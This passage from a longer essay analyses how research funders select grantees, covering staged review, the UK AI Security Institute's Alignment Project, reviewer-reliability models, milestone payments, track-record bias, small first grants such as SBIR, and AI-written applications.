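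Narrower topics exclude ideas that the funder did not think of, and they may favour people who already know the funder well. About 40 percent of Conventional applicants to the Air Force programme had won an award from it in the previous three years. Almost none of the Open applicants in 2020 had, although the Open calls were only two years old. However, a narrow topic also makes it easier to find suitable reviewers and lets people with irrelevant ideas see that they should not apply.

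In a call for proposals, as in a prize competition, a funder can specify the problem and leave the method open. A call for research on detecting sabotage by AI systems, open to any discipline, would exclude unrelated work but still allow statisticians to apply.

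## How does staged appraisal work, and what does it miss?

In staged appraisal, a funder briefly checks every application and reserves detailed review for the few that pass, which saves a lot of reviewing. It may also pay the grant in parts, so that it can stop if the work goes badly. However, the funder rejects most applicants on very little information, and reviewers at the later stages never see the applications that the first readers rejected.

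Suppose a funder receives 800 applications. Reading a short summary takes 20 minutes, and assessing a full proposal takes three reviewers four hours each. Assessing all 800 in full would take 9,600 hours. Reading 800 summaries and then assessing the best 100 in full takes about 1,470 hours.

Staging can also improve selection, because it directs more reviewing to the proposals that might win. In the previous section's model, a funder with 200 applicants, 20 awards and 600 reviews could expect the winners to average 1.32 standard deviations above the mean if every proposal got three reviews. If the funder instead gives each proposal one review, drops the worse half, gives the other 100 four more reviews each, and bases the final decision on all five, the winners' average rises to about 1.43. If it keeps only 40 after the first review and gives them ten more each, the average rises less, to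 about 1.38, because the harsher cut eliminates too many good proposals.

### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, companies and charities. It offered £50,000 to £1 million per project. AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals and funded 60, across 8 countries, according to a government press release on Granted AI, a site that lists grants.

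The expression of interest (EOI) was fairly substantial. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed 500 words for the problem and proposed solution, 500 for deliverables and a timetable, and 200 for the budget. Applicants also linked to their career history and listed their team's five most relevant research outputs.

AISI's *How to apply* set out five criteria:

- The proposal had to be relevant to the programme's aims.
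- The plan had to be feasible within its budget and timetable.
- The approach had to be innovative, going beyond small improvements to existing work.
- The results had to be actionable, meaning that other people could use them.
- The team and the resources it requested had to be likely to deliver the work.

An application had to pass all five criteria, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). This prevents a strong idea from making up for a poor plan, but it also gives reviewers five chances to reject a good proposal by mistake. If they correctly pass a good proposal on each criterion 95 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, it will pass all five only 77 percent of the time. The real loss is probably smaller, because a reviewer who likes a proposal tends to be generous on every criterion. AISI also told applicants that it would evaluate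 EOIs "holistically", so it is unclear how strictly reviewers applied the rule.

The fifth criterion, which covered expertise, experience and track record, would probably have been the hardest for the two statisticians from the earlier example. AISI warned career changers that they were less likely to be approved without evidence that they had successfully delivered work in the field.

AISI planned to announce the shortlist on 17 September 2025, one week after the EOI deadline. At 20 minutes each, reading 800 EOIs once would take 267 hours, or about 27 hours for each of ten readers. That is feasible in a week but leaves little time for second opinions. Applications opened on 30 July, so readers could have started earlier, but many applicants presumably waited until the last few days. AISI does not seem to have published how many people read each EOI or whether it announced the shortlist on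 time.

The first readers were AISI's "research sponsors", experts who then worked with the shortlisted applicants for three or four weeks. They advised on the research's scope, methods, risks and budget. This help is especially valuable to newcomers. A sponsor could have told the statisticians about existing work on monitoring AI before a reviewer marked them down for missing it. But sponsors helped only the one in eight applicants who had passed the first stage.

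AISI kept the sponsors off the final panel to avoid what it called "advocacy bias". I think this was right, because someone who has spent a month improving a proposal is badly placed to judge it. But the panel sees only the finished document, so it misses what a sponsor learns over several meetings about how the applicants respond to criticism and how much of the final plan was their own. A funder could keep sponsors off the panel and still ask them for a short factual note on these points.

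About 700 of the roughly 740 rejections came at the first stage, and AISI gave those applicants no individual feedback. An applicant who had misunderstood the call's scope got the same answer as one who had narrowly missed the shortlist. Recording one main reason for each of these first-stage rejections would have taken about 58 hours, at five minutes each.

### Planned and actual dates

AISI planned to announce its funding decisions between 5 and 19 November 2025 and wanted projects to start within two weeks of signing an agreement. It announced the 60 awards on 19 February 2026, three months after the last planned date. Some applicants may have heard earlier, but a delay like this is difficult for a team that has lined up a researcher to start in December.

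Money may explain part of the delay. After the first review, Geoffrey Irving, the Institute's chief scientist, wrote that about 100 applications were very promising and that this left a funding gap of £13 million to £17 million. By February, OpenAI, Microsoft and several other funders had joined, and the total had grown from £15 million to £27 million. The 60 awards average about £450,000, so the original £15 million would have paid for only 33. If AISI waited for the extra money, the wait probably allowed it to fund more than 20 additional good projects.

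In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) said that applications for the next round would open in the summer, and its *Our priority research areas* gave the same date a few weeks later. By August, AISI had written on the programme's website that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. It also wrote that the first round had awarded over £27 million. That was the whole fund as announced in February, so a second round would have needed new money.

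No second round seems to have opened since. On 24 October, the government promised the Institute another £120 million, but The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* does not mention grants to outside researchers. Irving writes in *Reflections on AISI* that he is leaving to start a nonprofit alignment research organisation.

The lack of a later round matters most to the applicants AISI rejected. AISI had told them they could revise their proposals and apply again, but without another round, rejections based on a quick first reading became final.

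### Two other calls

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, began its 2025 call with a 300-word EOI, a quarter of the length that AISI allowed. It expected to spend about $40 million over five months on grants of $50,000 to $5 million. It told people to have "a low bar" for applying and let them submit as many EOIs as they liked. It recommended that invited applicants send a full proposal within six weeks, though it set no strict deadline, and it aimed to decide within roughly two months of receiving one.

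This design lets applicants test an idea in an afternoon. The Astralis Foundation uses the same approach in its 2026 call, with a first application that should take under an hour if the applicant already has an idea. But 300 words are barely enough to describe a problem and a method. A reader can judge whether the project is relevant and perhaps whether it is new, but has to guess whether it is feasible.

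Open Philanthropy partly made up for this by answering some EOIs with "revise and resubmit" and keeping its form open for three months after the April deadline so those applicants could try again. It also assessed applications as they arrived, which gave applicants quicker answers. But it warned that its bar would rise as staff moved to other projects, so a proposal that would have succeeded in May might have failed in September. The call's page does not give the number of EOIs or awards, so we can't tell how selective its first stage was.

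AISI's Systemic Safety Grants funded research on protecting infrastructure and public services from AI-related risks, with awards of up to £200,000. AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* reports over 300 applications. More than 150 outside reviewers cut these to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and AISI chose the final 20.

The two AISI programmes accepted similar shares of applicants, about 7 percent in the Systemic Safety Grants and 7.5 percent in the Alignment Project. The Systemic Safety Grants shortlisted 27 percent of applicants after the first reading, and its panel then funded a quarter of the shortlist. The Alignment Project was stricter at the first reading, shortlisting only 13 percent, but then funded 59 percent of its shortlist.

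If the panel has better information than the first readers, a funder should let the panel do more of the rejecting. This takes more work. In the Alignment Project, AISI would have had to assess about 216 full proposals instead of 101 to shortlist the same share, and the sponsors would have had to help twice as many applicants or give each one half as much help.

None of these programmes' announcements shows whether the first stage picked the right people. They list the winners and describe the planned projects, but do not compare the winners with rejected applicants. It is also too early to judge most of the Alignment Project's grants, because AISI recommended that projects last 6 to 24 months.

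### How many strong proposals does a thin first stage lose?

We can estimate the loss using the same assumptions as in the previous section. Suppose quality follows a bell curve, a single review has a reliability of 0.3, and one proposal is two standard deviations above average. About 2 percent of proposals are this good, or 18 in a pool of 800.

Let r be the reliability of the score, q the proposal's quality and c the score it needs to reach the shortlist, with q and c in standard deviations from the mean. The chance of rejection is

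P(rejected) = Φ((c − q√r) / √(1 − r))

where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given point. With one review, √r is 0.55, so our excellent proposal will score 1.10 on average, not 2. Its score also varies with the choice of reader, by a standard deviation of √0.7, or 0.84. If the funder keeps the top quarter, c is 0.67. The chance of rejection is then Φ((0.67 − 1.10) / 0.84) = Φ(−0.50), or 31 percent.

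Averaging two reviews raises reliability to 0.46 and cuts the loss to about 18 percent. The next table gives the chance of rejecting the same proposal under different rules.

| Share of applicants kept | One review | Two reviews | Three reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 10% | 3% | 1% |
| Top quarter | 31% | 18% | 11% |
| Top eighth | 53% | 39% | 30% |

These figures come from a model, not from data on any actual fund. The Systemic Safety Grants kept about a quarter of applicants and the Alignment Project about an eighth, but nobody outside AISI knows how reliable their first readings were. Reviewers might do better than the model if exceptional ideas are obvious even in a short summary. They might do worse because the model's reliability of 0.3 comes from reviews of full applications, and an EOI contains much less information. With a reliability of 0.2, keeping the top quarter based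 on one review each would lose the excellent proposal 40 percent of the time.

A funder can't detect this loss by looking at its later stages. If the shortlist contains 100 good proposals, the panel will probably conclude that the first stage worked, but many other shortlists from the same pool would have impressed it just as much.

### Ways to reduce the loss

The simplest remedy is to ask only for what a short application can show. A reader can tell from 300 words whether a project fits the call, but not whether its budget is realistic. The funder can limit the first stage to relevance and the promise of the idea, and leave feasibility to the full proposal. This makes the shortlist longer, so the funder needs either more reviewers or an intermediate stage, such as a short phone call with each applicant.

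The funder can also get a second reading of borderline applications. Suppose it wants to keep a quarter of all applicants. After one reading, it passes the top eighth and rejects everyone below the top three-eighths. It then has the quarter in between read again and keeps the half with the higher combined scores. In the model, this cuts the chance of rejecting our excellent proposal from 31 percent to about 22 percent. Reading every application twice would cut it to 18 percent, so the funder gets nearly two-thirds of the benefit for a quarter of the extra work.

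The method doesn't help a proposal that the first reader strongly disliked, and the first reader strongly dislikes our excellent proposal 18 percent of the time. A funder worried about missing unusual ideas could also let first readers request a second opinion on any proposal they don't feel qualified to judge.

A funder can also readmit a few rejected EOIs at random and let those applicants submit full applications. This helps very few people directly. If AISI had readmitted 20 of its 700 rejected EOIs, each would have had about a 3 percent chance of being picked. The main benefit is that the funder learns how many good proposals it is missing, provided that the final panel doesn't know which applications were readmitted and that those applicants get the same help from sponsors as everyone else.

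Suppose the panel judged 3 of those 20 good enough to fund. The best estimate would be that 15 percent of the rejected EOIs, or about 105, could have led to fundable proposals. With such a small sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 38 percent. A funder would need to rescue more people or combine several rounds to get a precise figure. But if the panel wanted to fund 10 of the 20, about the same share as on the real shortlist, the first readers would clearly be adding almost nothing.

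Resubmission gives applicants another chance with a different reader. In the model, our excellent proposal would fail twice about 9 percent of the time if the second reader knew nothing of the first decision. Resubmission also helps weaker proposals. With the same cut-off, a proposal of exactly average quality would reach the shortlist 21 percent of the time with one attempt and 38 percent with two. The funder would have more EOIs to read and a longer shortlist of more mixed quality.

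This problem is smaller if applicants have to change their proposal before resubmitting it. AISI said it would reject exact copies, which discourages people from just trying their luck again, but rejected applicants who got no feedback had to guess what to change. Open Philanthropy's "revise and resubmit" is better targeted because it invites back only applicants whose ideas looked promising. AISI also encouraged unsuccessful applicants to the Systemic Safety Grants to apply to the Alignment Project. This way, a good proposal that was misjudged can get a second chance, as long as there is another call to apply to.

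Some researchers stop applying after a rejection, so an open invitation to reapply will not bring everyone back. A funder that wants a second look at a proposal should arrange one itself where it can.

### Paying by milestone

Milestone payments let a funder keep selecting after the award. Suppose a funder has £4 million, each project costs £400,000, and 30 percent of projects would succeed. If it pays for each project in full, it can support ten, of which three would succeed on average. It could instead pay £100,000 for a first phase, review the results, and continue with half the projects. It could then start 16 projects and finish eight with the same money.

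About 4.8 of those 16 projects would succeed if they all continued. If the review stops none of the projects that would succeed, the funder gets 4.8 successes instead of 3. If the review is no better than a coin toss, the funder gets only 2.4. The review has to keep at least 63 percent of the good projects for the staged approach to produce more successes. That may be easier in engineering, where a team may have a working prototype after six months, than in mathematics, where there may be nothing to show until the proof works.

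The choice of milestone matters too. A milestone that required the statisticians' program to catch 90 percent of attempted sabotage would penalize them for finding that it can't and tempt them to choose an easy test, as a badly chosen prize would. A better milestone would be to finish the planned experiment and report the result, whatever it is.

AISI pays Alignment Project grants by reimbursing teams each month for money they have already spent, on condition that they report on their milestones. If a team can't complete its project, AISI may end the funding or ask for part of it back unless the team gives valid reasons. This protects public money well, but it moves much of the risk to the team.

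A grant of £450,000 over 18 months comes to £25,000 a month. If AISI took a month to check each report and pay, the team would have spent £50,000 before it received anything. A university can easily cover this, but two researchers who have just left their jobs probably cannot. AISI said it would usually pair independent researchers with an organisation to receive and manage the grant, but this solves the problem only if that organisation has money to spare. AISI may also make one advance payment, only in exceptional circumstances.

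AISI's *Grants* describes its Challenge Fund as offering up to £200,000 for research on AI security. At first, the fund paid grantees only when the project was complete. Three months after the launch, AISI switched to monthly payments because applicants had said that cash flow was a problem, particularly for smaller organisations.

HM Treasury has gone further. Its *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026) offers some payments upfront, on the grounds that small companies with good ideas lose public contracts because they lack the cash reserves or track record of larger ones. The scheme pays companies to build and prove new technology, but a new AI safety group may have the same difficulty.

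A funder can keep most of the protection without asking grantees to cover expenses up front. It can pay for each phase in advance and hold back the next payment until it has seen the report. If a team disappears or does nothing, the funder loses one phase's money. For a new group, the first phase can be short.

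## How can applicants without a track record be judged?

An applicant's earlier work is evidence of ability. A researcher who has finished three good projects will probably finish a fourth, and a funder that ignored this would waste money. But a newcomer often needs a grant to produce the evidence that wins grants, so a funder that relies heavily on track record will keep giving grants to people who already have funding.

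*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) examined the funding competition mentioned earlier, in which applicants who narrowly won later received more than twice as much money as those who narrowly lost. The competition offered €250,000 to people who had recently finished a doctorate. It was part of a Dutch programme that had given €2.4 billion to 3,660 researchers since 2000.

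After eight years, the gap was about €180,000, not counting the first grant. Of the winners, 26 percent eventually won a grant in the same programme's mid-career competition, compared with 10 percent of the losers. Winning the first grant also raised the chance of becoming a full professor from 19 to 28 percent. Yet it had no detectable effect on how much the researchers published or how often others cited them, so their later success doesn't seem to have come from better research.

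Of the applicants who won a first grant, 59 percent applied for a mid-career grant, compared with only 40 percent of the losers. Winners also succeeded more often when they applied, about 44 percent of the time compared with 25 percent for losers. Reviewers may have treated the first grant as a mark of quality, or the winners may have had more time to write good proposals.

A larger study, *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, found the same pattern at six funders in Europe and North America, but the effect was much smaller. Among applicants near the cut-off, 20 percent of winners and 18 percent of losers later won another grant. The difference came from winners applying more often, and reviewers did not give them higher scores. The study followed applicants only within a single funder, so it would have missed rejected researchers who found money elsewhere. Still,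 the evidence that rejection discourages people is stronger than the evidence that reviewers favour previous winners. Bol and colleagues suggest telling unsuccessful applicants how close they came, which would cost funders little.

These results also suggest that funders should treat a list of past grants as weaker evidence than a list of past results. Two researchers of equal ability can have very different funding histories because one scored slightly higher at age 30. If an application form asks for publications, software and data, reviewers can at least examine the work itself.

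Reviewers can also learn something from a newcomer's proposal. In the NIH analysis described earlier, a worse score went with a 15 percent drop in citations after adjusting for applicants' backgrounds, and only slightly more, about 20 percent, without the adjustment. So applicants' CVs don't explain most of what the scores predicted. But the reviewers knew who the applicants were, so the study doesn't show how well they would judge a proposal from a stranger.

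### Work samples and paid trials

A work sample is a small piece of the kind of work the grant would pay for. It is most useful when it tests what the funder is unsure about. The two statisticians from the earlier example have published on clinical trials for fifteen years, so the funder can assume they know how to design an experiment but doesn't know whether they understand AI monitoring. The funder could ask them to rerun the code from a published test of a monitoring program and write two pages on the weaknesses of its design. A specialist could run their code and read the two pages in about an hour.

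A work sample from a beginner with no publications has to show more, including whether the person can choose a sensible question. An existing project may be better than a set exercise because it shows what the applicant does without instructions. The reviewer should ask which parts the applicant did, since most research code has several authors and AI tools may have written some of it.

The best evidence on work samples comes from hiring. In 2022, Sackett and colleagues reanalysed decades of research on how well selection methods predict job performance. The average correlation was 0.33 for work samples, 0.42 for structured interviews, the highest of any method, and only 0.19 for unstructured interviews. Earlier reviews had put both work samples and structured interviews above 0.5, but Sackett and colleagues argued that those reviews had overcorrected for range restriction, the problem described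 earlier with the trainee pilots.

None of these correlations is high. If scores and performance both follow bell curves, the higher-scoring of two candidates will perform better about 64 percent of the time with a structured interview, 61 percent with a work sample and 56 percent with an unstructured interview, compared with 50 percent if the scores were random. Combining a work sample with a structured interview could raise the correlation to 0.53 if they measured completely different things, but they probably overlap a good deal.

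It's unclear how well these figures apply to research grants. Most of the hiring studies compared test scores with supervisors' ratings in jobs that many people do, where an employer knows what good performance looks like. A research funder cares more about rare, excellent results, which depend partly on luck and on the choice of problem. The figures are probably a better guide to competent work than to discoveries.

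Work samples also take time, and people with demanding jobs or children have less of it. If 300 applicants each spend 20 hours on an exercise, they spend 6,000 hours in total, and most get nothing. The funder can avoid much of this burden by asking only shortlisted applicants for a sample, or by paying applicants for the work.

In a short paid trial, the funder hires the applicant for perhaps two to four weeks to work on a defined task. The funder can then see how the person handles a failed experiment, asks for help and reports bad news, very little of which shows in a two-hour exercise. Trials suit applicants who are between jobs, but someone in full-time employment may not be able to take a month off, and some work visas forbid outside work. Trials also reward speed, so a mathematician who needs six months to understand a problem properly could look poor after three weeks.

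### Structured interviews and references

In a structured interview, every applicant answers the same questions, and the interviewers score each answer against a written scale before they discuss them. For research grants, it is useful to ask about decisions the applicant has made or will have to make. The interviewers might ask the statisticians which result would convince them to abandon their plan, or what they would do if the AI company withdrew access to its model after two months. Using the scale, they could give the top mark for a specific fallback experiment and a low mark for a promise to "adapt as needed".

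Structure matters because interviewers in an ordinary conversation tend to ask applicants different questions and then cannot compare the answers. Structure may also reduce the advantage of applicants who have friends in common with the interviewer. Confident speakers and native speakers will keep some of their advantage. Sending the questions a day in advance should reduce it further, but the answers will be more rehearsed. Two interviewers spending half an hour each on 60 shortlisted applicants would need 60 hours in total, which most funders can manage.

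References are cheaper but depend on whom the applicant knows. A referee can describe things that don't appear on a form, such as whether the applicant finishes projects. But applicants choose their own referees, who have little reason to be critical. A funder will learn more by asking for facts than for praise. It might ask what the applicant personally built, how late it was, and whether the referee would pay for the next project from their own budget.

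Funders also tend to trust referees they already know. This can bring back the bias that an open call is meant to avoid, because a newcomer from outside the field may not know anyone the funder has heard of. The statisticians' referees, for example, would be medical researchers. The funder should accept them as good witnesses to the pair's reliability and use another method to assess the pair's knowledge of AI. Some funders solve the problem of trust by using regrantors, who receive a budget to make grants on their own judgement and may know the applicant personally.

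### A host or mentor who shares responsibility

A host institution can supply things an individual lacks, such as a payroll, accounts and someone to contact if problems arise. In the Alignment Project, AISI signs its agreement with the host organisation and pays the host, which passes money on to any outside collaborators. The host bears the risks of the collaborators it has chosen, so it has a reason to check them, and it can often do this better than a distant funder.

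The arrangement makes the researcher depend on the host. If a grantee in the Alignment Project moves to another university, AISI terminates the agreement. A newcomer who has fallen out with their department might therefore have to choose between staying and losing the grant. Hosts also affect who can apply, because a cautious university may refuse to take on someone it doesn't know.

A mentor shares responsibility for the research rather than for the money. A specialist in AI monitoring who agreed to meet the statisticians every two weeks could stop them from repeating old work. The offer is also evidence that the project has promise, since a busy expert is unlikely to give time to a hopeless one. But a famous person can lend their name to an application without doing any work, so the funder should ask how many hours the mentor has promised, and perhaps pay for them. Otherwise, well-connected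 applicants will list impressive mentors who never read a draft.

### Hiding applicants' names

Another approach is dual-anonymous review, in which applicants and reviewers don't know each other's identities. The Space Telescope Science Institute adopted it in 2018 for proposals to use the Hubble Space Telescope. In most earlier rounds, proposals led by men had succeeded more often than those led by women. In the first anonymous round, 8.7 percent of proposals led by women succeeded, compared with 8.0 percent of those led by men. That round alone is weak evidence of a change, because the institute approved only about 40 proposals, and one award going to a man instead of a woman would have reversed the order.

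Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a study of Canadian health research funding that found a similar pattern. When reviewers concentrated on the scientist, 13.9 percent of men's applications and 9.2 percent of women's succeeded. When they concentrated on the proposed research, men's and women's success rates did not differ significantly. The gap might partly reflect differences in men's and women's track records, but this is what we would expect if reviewers are more prejudiced when judging people than when judging plans.

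The NSF has also tried removing names from proposals on evolution and climate change, and reviewers ranked them very differently than under the usual procedure. Reviewers disagree so often that two ordinary panels would also have produced different rankings, so this result does not show that the anonymous rankings were better.

Gigerenzer and colleagues note that anonymous review ignores past performance, which helps to predict success, and may favour people who are better at writing proposals than at carrying them out. Anonymity can also fail in small fields, where reviewers guess which laboratory a proposal came from. They would then still recognise established researchers but not newcomers.

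The effect of hiding CVs on unproven applicants depends on why they are unproven. A talented beginner loses almost nothing, because their CV was nearly blank, but the statisticians would lose fifteen years of evidence that they can run a careful study. Hubble is a favourable case for hiding CVs because the institute operates the telescope and delivers the data. Applicants for a two-year grant have to hire people, build the experiment and keep it going, so their competence matters more.

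A funder can get much of the benefit of both methods by judging the idea and the team separately. Reviewers first score the ideas without seeing who proposed them. Staff then reveal the names of the best-scoring applicants and check whether each team can do the work, rejecting only those that clearly can't. If the panel could rescore everything once it saw the names, the anonymous stage would achieve very little. A milder option is to limit how much reputation counts. The Australian Research Council gives 70 percent of the weight to the proposal and 30 percent to the researcher.

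### Small first grants

A small first grant lets the funder see how an applicant performs, whereas all the methods described so far try to predict it. The grant pays for useful work, and the funder can base the next decision on the results instead of the applicant's promises.

The best evidence comes from the Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) programme, the US federal scheme that the Air Force used for its Open calls. At the Department of Energy, a firm first applies for a Phase 1 award, which pays for about nine months of work to show that an idea is practical. Winners can then apply for a larger Phase 2 award. In 2013, Phase 1 awards were worth up to $150,000 and Phase 2 awards up to $1 million. Schonander (2026) gives current amounts of roughly $200,000 and $1 million across federal agencies.

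*Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) studied the firms that applied to the department and found that a Phase 1 award about doubled a firm's chance of later attracting venture capital and had large positive effects on patents and revenue. In an earlier version of the research, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014), the chance of venture capital rose from 10 to 19 percent and the chance of earning any revenue from 52 to 63 percent. Both estimates come from comparing firms just above and just below the cut-off for an award.

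Howell thinks awards are more likely to help firms by paying for tests that show investors the technology works than by acting as an official seal of quality. The officials had ranked every applicant, and their rankings did not predict which firms would do well once she allowed for who had received the money, so their approval should matter little to a sensible investor. One winner, Oscilla Power, was developing a generator driven by ocean waves. It received a Phase 1 award in May 2011 to model and test a prototype, and raised $1.6 million from investors that November. Its chief executive said that the tests had helped, rather than the prestige.

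The department's experts couldn't tell which of the better applicants would succeed, but their small awards did a lot of good. This is encouraging for funders who doubt they can choose among newcomers.

The awards had the largest effect on firms with little history. In a later report for the department, *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*, Howell (2019) estimated that winners no more than two years old obtained 12 times as many patents within three years as similar losers. Among older firms, the ratio was 1.75, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. The figure of 12 comes from a fairly small sample and is probably imprecise, but the pattern recurs elsewhere in the data. The effect on patents, weighted by citations, fell by about 20 percent for each earlier award a firm had received from the department.

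Phase 2 achieved much less for the money than Phase 1. Howell estimated that it led to at most 2 additional citation-weighted patents for up to $1 million, while Phase 1 led to about 1.4 for $150,000. Phase 2 also had no detectable effect on employment, wages or revenue. The Phase 2 estimates are less reliable than those for Phase 1, because there were too few applicants to compare firms near the cut-off. However, if officials gave Phase 2 awards to the better firms, the true effect would be smaller than the estimate.

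In 2012, the department spent $38 million on 257 Phase 1 awards and $112 million on 111 Phase 2 awards. Moving all the Phase 2 money to Phase 1 would have supported about 750 more firms. Howell does not recommend this, partly because many firms may apply for the first award in the hope of winning the second. Phase 2 firms may also produce fewer patents because they are busy bringing a product to market. She concludes, as quoted in NYU Stern's *SBIR Grants Boost Successful Outcomes for Clean-Energy Startups*, that one-time grants to small, young firms may stimulate more innovation than fewer, larger grants that follow firms through several stages. The same summary reports no measurable effect of the awards for conventional technologies such as coal and natural gas.

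### One large grant or ten small ones?

Suppose a funder has £600,000 and 100 applications from unknown researchers, and a researcher costs £120,000 a year. It could give all the money to the team with the top-scoring application, which would pay for five researcher-years. Or it could give ten applicants £30,000 each for three months, compare their results, and give the best two another £150,000 each, enough for 15 more months.

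We can compare the two plans with the model used earlier, in which quality follows a bell curve. If application scores have a reliability of 0.3, the best score out of 100 will be about 2.5 standard deviations above average, but that applicant's true quality will average only 2.5 × √0.3 = 1.37. The true quality of the ten best-scoring applicants will average 0.95, so the single winner should be better than a typical member of the ten.

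The ten still differ greatly from each other, because their scores revealed so little. Their true quality has a standard deviation of about 0.87. Suppose three months of work is a better guide than an application, with a reliability of 0.6 among applicants in general. Within this group of ten, the results would then have a correlation of about 0.73 with true quality. The best two of ten draws from a bell curve are on average 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected quality of the two renewed researchers is

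0.95 + 1.27 × 0.73 × 0.87 = 1.76

This is clearly better than 1.37. If the trial were no more reliable than the application, the renewed pair would still average about 1.49. The plan does worse than the single grant only if the trial's reliability is below about 0.2, which could happen if three months were too short to produce anything.

To get this improvement, the funder spends half the money on three-month grants, and eight of the ten researchers then have to stop. Their work may have some value, since they are also better than the average applicant, but three months is not long. The two who continue get 18 months each. If the problem needs a team working together for years, the funder may do better to accept the worse odds of the single grant. Small grants suit questions where one person can get a first result quickly.

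They also need short applications. Howell reports that applying for an SBIR award can occupy one or two employees full time for two months. Howell's 2019 report says the department's competitions had on average 11 applicants for 1.7 awards. If every applicant took that long, together they would spend 13 to 26 months of work per award, each of which funds a nine-month project. Applying for a £30,000 grant should take a day or two at most.

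Renewal does not always keep the best people. About 37 percent of Phase 1 winners never applied for Phase 2. Among those that raised venture capital within two years of the first award, 55 percent did not apply. This was partly good for the department, because private investors had taken over funding them. A research funder may be less happy to lose its most promising grantees to jobs at AI companies. It can keep more of them by deciding on renewals before the first grant runs out, so that nobody goes three months without a salary.

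### Inability and fraud

A missing track record is a reason to doubt an applicant's ability, but not their honesty. A fraudster may have an excellent CV, possibly someone else's. Funders should therefore check identity and finances separately from ability, and apply the same checks to well-known applicants.

AISI checks that each applicant's organisation exists and is financially viable, and it uses Spotlight, a UK government tool for examining grant applicants. Researchers abroad must also pass anti-money-laundering checks. AISI stops an application if it finds a risk of fraud, financial instability or a failure to meet the eligibility rules. Financial instability is a reasonable worry for a funder that wants its projects finished, but a new group often has unstable finances because nobody has funded it yet. Paying in advance in small instalments, or through a host, can solve that problem,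 but it would not make it safe to fund an applicant who lied about who they are.

The amount of checking should depend on the money at stake. Suppose one applicant in a hundred is fraudulent and an extra check costs £200 and catches half of them. On a £30,000 grant, the check prevents an average loss of £150, so it costs more than it saves. On a £500,000 grant, it prevents an average loss of £2,500. Some checking of small grants is still worthwhile, because a funder that never checks will soon attract more than one fraud in a hundred. A reasonable scale might look like this:

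| Size of grant | Identity | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Under £10,000 | Identity document and a video call | Bank account in the applicant's name |
| £10,000 to £100,000 | Also a call to a referee, using contact details the funder found itself | Two payments, with a short report in between |
| Over £100,000 | Also the organisation's registration and who controls it | Accounts, a named person responsible for the budget, and receipts |

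The Department of Energy relied on a similar principle. Howell writes that the department paid Phase 1 awards in a lump sum and did not monitor how firms spent them, but a firm had to show progress before it could apply for Phase 2. A firm could take the $150,000 and do nothing, but it would then have trouble getting a second award. This approach is cheaper than inspecting every invoice, and it spares honest newcomers paperwork they have no staff to handle.

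### Rules that decide before review

Eligibility rules can exclude an unproven applicant before anyone reads the proposal. Some rules are unavoidable, since a government must know whom it is paying. Others follow from the funder's purpose, such as the rule that SBIR awards go only to American-owned companies with fewer than 500 employees. The rules that do the most damage to an open call are usually administrative ones that staff wrote with universities in mind.

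The Alignment Project required the lead applicant to have an employment contract with the host organisation for the whole grant period. A postdoctoral researcher with a year left on their contract could not lead an 18-month project unless the university extended the contract. It is unclear whether the hosts that AISI offered to find for independent researchers would also have had to employ them. The two statisticians would meet the employment requirement if they stayed at their university, but might fail it if they resigned to work on AI full time, even though their ability and plan would be the same.

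The budget rules could also exclude people. AISI would not pay for training, because it expected teams to have the necessary skills already. This is understandable for a programme meant to produce results within two years, but awkward when the call invited people from other disciplines. The statisticians could charge for time spent on their experiment, but apparently not for a course on how AI models work.

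A funder can find such problems by testing its rules on a few imaginary applicants before the call opens. These might include a doctoral student, a software engineer with savings and no employer, and a three-person group that registered last month. When a rule excludes one of them, staff should ask what risk the rule prevents and whether a host, a smaller first payment or a different contract would also prevent that risk.

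Doctoral students usually have no employment contract, so they could be collaborators in the Alignment Project but not lead applicants. If AISI shortlisted a proposal led by a student, it would ask the team to name an employed member as leader instead. The student could still do the research, but the grant would count toward the track record of someone who already had a job.

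## What do AI-written applications and AI reviewers change?

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made applications much easier to write. They may also make applications easier to assess, but there is less evidence for that.

Funders used to be able to learn something about applicants from a well-written proposal. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* sets out the theory that a signal is credible only if producing it takes knowledge and effort that some candidates have and others lack. Suppose a convincing proposal on monitoring AI takes a specialist 60 hours to write and a novice 300. Most novices will give up or submit something visibly thin, so a reviewer can infer a fair amount about the applicant from a fluent proposal with the right references. If a language model cuts both times to five hours, the reviewer can infer much less.

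Some of the lost information was misleading. The two statisticians from the earlier example, or a good researcher who writes poor English, would have looked weaker on paper than they were, and a model can fix that in an afternoon. It is less clear whether this helps them win. Editors at *Organization Science*, a management journal, ran nearly 7,000 submissions through AI-detection software. EdexLive's *AI use in scientific submissions to major academic journal up by 42%* reports that newcomers to the field and teams from non-English-speaking institutions gained little from AI writing. Cohen's *AI is flooding peer review* reports that papers with more AI text were harder to read and that the journal rejected them more often. Grant reviewers may react differently from journal reviewers.

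### Rising numbers

Compared with 2022, twelve funders in six countries received 17 percent more applications in 2024 and 57 percent more in 2025, according to *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* from the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), which studies how funders work. That implies growth of about a third in 2025 alone. The three-year increase ranged from 14 percent for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships to 142 percent for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships. Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon, who collected the figures, think AI caused a significant part of the rise.

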